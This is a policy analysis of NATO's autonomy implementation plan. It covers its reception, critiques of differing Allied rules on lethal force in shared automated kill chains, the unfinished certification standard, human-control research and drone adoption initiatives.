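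| Deputy Secretary General | Mircea Geoană | Radmila Shekerinska |

Edwards, a physicist and former British diplomat, may no longer head the section. NATO's vacancy notice for her post, *Head, Innovation Policy and Ecosystems*, lists an application deadline of 12 July 2026 and a final selection planned for early October. NATO does not appear to have announced an appointment. The head manages six people, coordinates policies on emerging technologies and advises on the responsible use of AI. NATO has not said publicly who is responsible for the autonomy plan, but this section seems the most likely.

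Loutas is now Director of Innovation, according to Supernova Fest's *Nikolaos Loutas*. In a 2026 podcast, Eastern Frontline's *How Innovation is Redefining the Battlefield*, he predicted that autonomous drones would arrive before long and said NATO would have to work out how they fit with its command and control systems. He thought abstract talk about responsible AI could make "a very interesting philosophical conversation" but did not help armed forces. He preferred to break the subject down into practical questions, such as whether a use is lawful, who is accountable and whether the data are good.

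The latest reorganisation put innovation policy in the same division as armaments and relations with the defence industry. That should make it easier to get autonomous systems into service, but it may also make restraint a lower priority. In the 2026 vacancy notice for the new head of section, NATO set out three main challenges: matching innovation to military requirements, deploying new technologies faster and bringing in more suppliers. It listed responsible use further down, among the routine duties.

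## How the plan was received and what has been done since

The plan drew little notice in October 2022, and few analysts have discussed it at any length since. Oktenli (2026) makes the most substantial criticism in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, arguing that Allies are connecting their machines without agreeing whose rules on lethal force apply. NATO has greatly expanded its work on drones since then, but only the Review Board has a documented connection with the plan. The board's certification standard is almost three years overdue and has not been published.

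### Early reactions

NATO's announcement of 13 October 2022 mentioned the plan in a single clause, which gave reporters little reason to write about autonomy. ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, began with the Review Board, as NATO had, and then covered the alliance's new "vision" for digital transformation. *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI* (2022), a notice from the digital policy project CADE, also focused on the board.

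Skip Davis and Lorenz Meier mentioned the plan in one sentence of an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, apparently in 2023. They wrote that NATO was using the plan and the AI Strategy to focus on responsible use, "green autonomy" and protecting the alliance's technological edge. This list repeats the headings of the plan's public summary almost word for word, so the sentence describes the plan without assessing it. Davis and Meier wanted Allies to align their national work on autonomy faster and to buy drones that run compatible operating systems, because a swarm needs the same coordinating software on every machine. The reasoning is sound, though Meier runs Auterion, a drone software company, and had a commercial interest in the recommendation.

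Four months after ministers endorsed the plan, Idarand (2023) argued for its general approach in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for an Estonian think tank. Idarand considered a binding treaty on autonomous weapons politically unrealistic and unnecessary, and thought that organisations with shared values, such as NATO and the EU, might be better placed to agree on standards.

The same paper contains a reason to doubt that NATO could agree on strict rules. At a CCW review conference in December 2021, 16 states accused some governments of abusing the consensus rule and pointed to the United States, Britain, India and Russia. Six of the 16 were NATO members: Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Finland and Sweden, which have since joined NATO, also signed. Estonia saw no need for a new legal instrument. Allies thus publicly disagreed about how to regulate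 autonomous weapons ten months before they endorsed a common policy on autonomy.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons do not appear to have responded to the plan. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of hundreds of organisations, was working for a treaty. In November 2022, a month after the ministers met, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a proposal for negotiating one outside the CCW. The campaigners' silence on the plan doesn't imply approval, since they may not have noticed it, and the public summary contained no specific rule on human control to praise or attack.

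### Whose rules govern a shared weapon

Oktenli, writing in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, treats the plan as part of a largely successful effort to make Allied machines work together. The article is about the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. Since the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, armed forces have divided these steps among several machines with different levels of autonomy. A decoy might draw out air defences for another system to destroy, while a loitering munition picks its own target and a person confirms the follow-up strike.

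Oktenli then imagines three Allies sharing such a chain. The first requires a person to authorise each attack. The second lets a machine attack on its own inside an area commanders have approved in advance. The third regards the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. NATO's principles require all three to keep their systems accountable and governable, but do not specify whose rule prevails when the systems act together within a second.

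Responsibility for a mistake could fall on the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for attack. Nobody has decided in advance which of them would be responsible. A cautious government might discover afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules prohibited. Oktenli concedes that this is "not yet a live crisis" but expects it to become more likely as Allies put faster systems on shared networks.

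Oktenli argues that a coalition cannot rely on its commander to decide, because armed forces automate the chain precisely so that it can run faster than a commander can deliberate. NATO's targeting doctrine, which has several phases and points for the commander's decision, is too slow for such a chain. This argument is convincing for decisions during an attack, but less so for decisions beforehand, since a commander can still limit the area, the duration and the kinds of target before switching anything on.

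Oktenli probably overstates NATO's progress on the machines. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a paper on autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, lists common standards for building and operating them among the capabilities Allies would still have to develop. The paper supports Oktenli on authority, saying that command systems will need to support "clearly defined authorities for machine-led operations" and that this requires new doctrine. JAPCC does not speak for NATO, but it is close enough to Allied air forces to know whether they had already settled the matter.

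### How far Allies' policies differ

Oktenli uses Germany and the United States as examples of the disagreement. The evidence for Germany comes from the 2021 coalition agreement, in which the governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to press for an international ban. That coalition has since left office, and it is unclear whether Friedrich Merz's government has renewed the promise.

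For the American position, Oktenli cites Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012 and that Oktenli treats as still current in August 2026. It permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that official guidance describes as deliberately flexible. The American and German policies conflict less than Oktenli suggests. If a commander chose the area and the type of target, a weapon might meet the American standard and still not operate "entirely" without human control. The passage Oktenli cites does not make clear how much control Germany requires, or therefore whether it would accept such a weapon.

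More recent evidence is stronger. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from Idarand's former think tank, argues that competition with China has led the second Trump administration to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI Strategy. A presidential memorandum calls for the military to adopt the most advanced AI faster, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. According to ICDS, European governments care more about safety, transparency and accountability, and do not regard speed as an end in itself.

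European Allies had also assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the common principles. If they do not, the disagreement could arise within a single European army that operates American drones. Allies' differences also showed in September 2026, when Turkey put on record that the CCW's new text does not require constant direct human control. How much Allies differ in a particular operation depends on rules of engagement, which governments mostly keep secret.

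### The case for national control, and Oktenli's remedy

The best reply to Oktenli is that Allies never meant to have a common threshold. Each government decides when its own forces may kill. Allies acknowledged in NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) that they also develop their military capabilities "almost entirely" on their own. JAPCC's handbook on AI likewise leaves human commanders responsible for complying with humanitarian law, NATO's principles and national rules.

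Allies have also fought together under different rules. In Afghanistan, governments placed restrictions known as "caveats" on what their troops could do, and commanders planned around them. By the same logic, an Ally with strict rules can apply them to its own weapons and stay out of attacks it would not authorise.

This works well if one country controls the whole weapon, but less well if a Dutch radar finds a target and another Ally's munition attacks it three seconds later. The Dutch have then contributed to the strike without firing, and had no time to object. Countries that share intelligence have always run a similar risk, but they could usually ask questions before the strike. With a fast automated chain, they would have to settle the terms before connecting the radar.

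Oktenli's remedy would make them do so:

- Each participating state declares its threshold in a form that machines can read.
- The shared system applies the strictest threshold that any participant has declared.
- The system logs which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
- Allies rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their joint exercises.

The log and the rehearsals would cost little and would fit NATO's existing principle of traceability. The rule that the strictest threshold wins is harder to justify. During a missile attack, it could let the most cautious government hold up everyone's defence, much as one government can hold up a policy under NATO's consensus rule, but allies would have only seconds to resolve the matter. They could exempt missile defence, but would then have to agree on what counts as defence, which is one of the disagreements Oktenli describes.

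A phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also be hard to turn into a machine-readable setting, and governments may not want to reveal their exact limits, even to allies. An Ally that disliked the strictest setting could disconnect and act alone, which would defeat the purpose of interoperability, though it would at least be clear who was responsible.

### Standards and toolkits

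NATO has not published an assessment of its progress on the plan's outcomes. On its innovation page, which it updated on 30 November 2026, NATO mentions the plan in a timeline but not among its "current strategies". Its 2024 biotechnology strategy is missing from that list too, so the omission does not show that NATO has dropped the plan.

The first outcome was a shared characterisation of autonomous systems. CEPA's article quotes a NATO definition of an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters" and may follow an unpredictable course. NATO does not appear to have announced that this is the characterisation ministers wanted, and the definition does not help an Ally decide how much autonomy a weapon may have.

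The Review Board has the clearest link to the plan, because NATO named it in the public summary as a means of applying the principles to autonomous systems. The board first met on 7 February 2023, with lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists among its members. NATO said then that the certification standard would be complete by the end of 2023. The standard was meant to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", especially on governability, traceability and reliability.

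There is no public sign that the board has finished the standard. In *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 article for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid describes NATO as still developing its certification framework and finds no overarching NATO standard on bias mitigation. Meanwhile, NATO's start-up accelerator has chosen companies that make AI-powered autonomous drones. McDermid also mentions a 2026 research paper from NATO's scientists that proposes a way to assess AI systems against all six principles, but this is not yet a standard. The board may have completed an internal version, but NATO said the standard was meant to help industry as well as institutions, and companies can't follow it until they have access to it.

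The toolkits have gone better. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who ran the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said that his team had "co-developed a version of the toolkit with NATO", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The American original is an interactive checklist that takes officials through the relevant laws, ethics and good practice, and the NATO version follows the alliance's six principles. Johnson hoped that Allies with similar procedures could accept one another's certificates instead of testing every system again.

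The Pentagon published its own toolkit online, but the NATO version is not public. The Review Board presumably helped develop the NATO version, since toolkits are among its tasks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon still supports this work under its new AI strategy.

The revised AI Strategy of July 2024 does not mention the plan or autonomous systems. It keeps the six principles and calls for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI. It also says that NATO needs to understand better which testers and certification bodies are available, which suggests the groundwork for certification was still incomplete about six months after the original deadline. Another aim is to deal with the "convergence" of AI and other new technologies, which could include autonomy, though NATO did not elaborate.

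### Research on human control

NATO's scientists have done more on human control than its policymakers have. On 14 January 2026 the Science and Technology Organization published a report on "meaningful human control", a stricter term that the AI Strategy does not use. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the report sets out 17 possible approaches, including technical design, measures of how well operators understand a situation, and training. The researchers treat control as something that people, machines and organisations must maintain together throughout a system's life, so a stop button would not be enough if its operator did not know what the machine was doing.

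The report also introduces a "holistic bowtie model" of how the different methods affect one another, from the individual operator up to society. According to Nordic Defence Sector, its authors stress that there is no universal solution and hope that others will develop the methods further. They also found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but no agreement on what it means in practice. The report is therefore unlikely to give an Ally an agreed minimum level of human control for a loitering munition.

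The plan did not prompt this research. A study of the subject was already in NATO's research programme in 2021, the year before the plan. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper that builds on the group's findings, says the group worked for about four years. No source connects the finished report with the plan. The report could still help Allies create the "clear pathways" to responsible use that ministers wanted, if a NATO committee turned some of the 17 approaches into requirements.

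### Faster adoption, exercises and the eastern flank

Allies have made more visible progress in testing and buying drones. In June 2025 their leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims, in most cases, to bring new technology into service within 24 months of identifying a need. NATO wants market research to take about three months, and testing and integration about 12. Allies also agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". The Rapid Adoption Action Plan cites the Principles of Responsible Use in one sentence and does not mention the autonomy plan.

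It also created "NATO Innovation Badges" for products that have passed tests and security checks. A badge shows that a product is mature, but nothing in the text ties it to the six principles. NATO could easily have also required a responsible AI certificate for autonomous systems, but it would first need the certification standard.

The same document introduced permanent testing sites called Innovation Ranges. Six Allies signed a letter of intent to set up a network of them, and the range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March 2026, according to NATO. NATO does not attribute the range to the autonomy plan, but manufacturers could use such a site for the tests that the principle of reliability requires.

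REPMUS, an annual exercise with uncrewed maritime systems in Portugal, is the best evidence that Allies "regularly" experiment with such machines. The 2026 edition ran from 31 August to 25 September. It involved more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems, 60 research and development companies and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026). But the series is older than the plan, and the totals do not show how many of the machines were autonomous rather than steered by a person. They also do not show whether boats from different countries could work as one system, which is what ministers wanted. Nguyen's 2024 slides mention a proposal to start pooling underwater data through exercises such as REPMUS, which would be a modest step in that direction.

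At their Ankara summit in July 2026, Allies also announced Drone Edge, which will put more than $40 billion into counter-drone systems over five years. It relates to the plan's outcome on defending against new threats, but NATO again presents it as a separate initiative. Allies also want five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027, so they evidently expect people to keep flying many drones.

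The balance may be different on the eastern flank. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would place sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres of NATO's border with Russia and Belarus. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top military commander, has drafted a strategy that uses the initiative's low-cost drones and "AI-enabled targeting" to defeat a Russian attack, according to The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026).

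TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* reports that human operators will have the final say on whether a drone may strike. The only named officer it quotes on this is Major Ben Schiff of the US Army, the product manager for the initiative's data network. Schiff said "the humans are deciding what the drone does" but do not need to fly it, "because we don't have a million pilots". He was describing how the system is supposed to work, not a published NATO rule, and "deciding what the drone does" could mean approving each strike or only assigning a mission.

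The network will also combine data from several members' drones, sensors and satellites, much like the shared system in Oktenli's example. A human operator with the final say would slow the chain enough for someone to exercise judgement. Schiff does not specify in the published remarks which country's rules that operator would follow.
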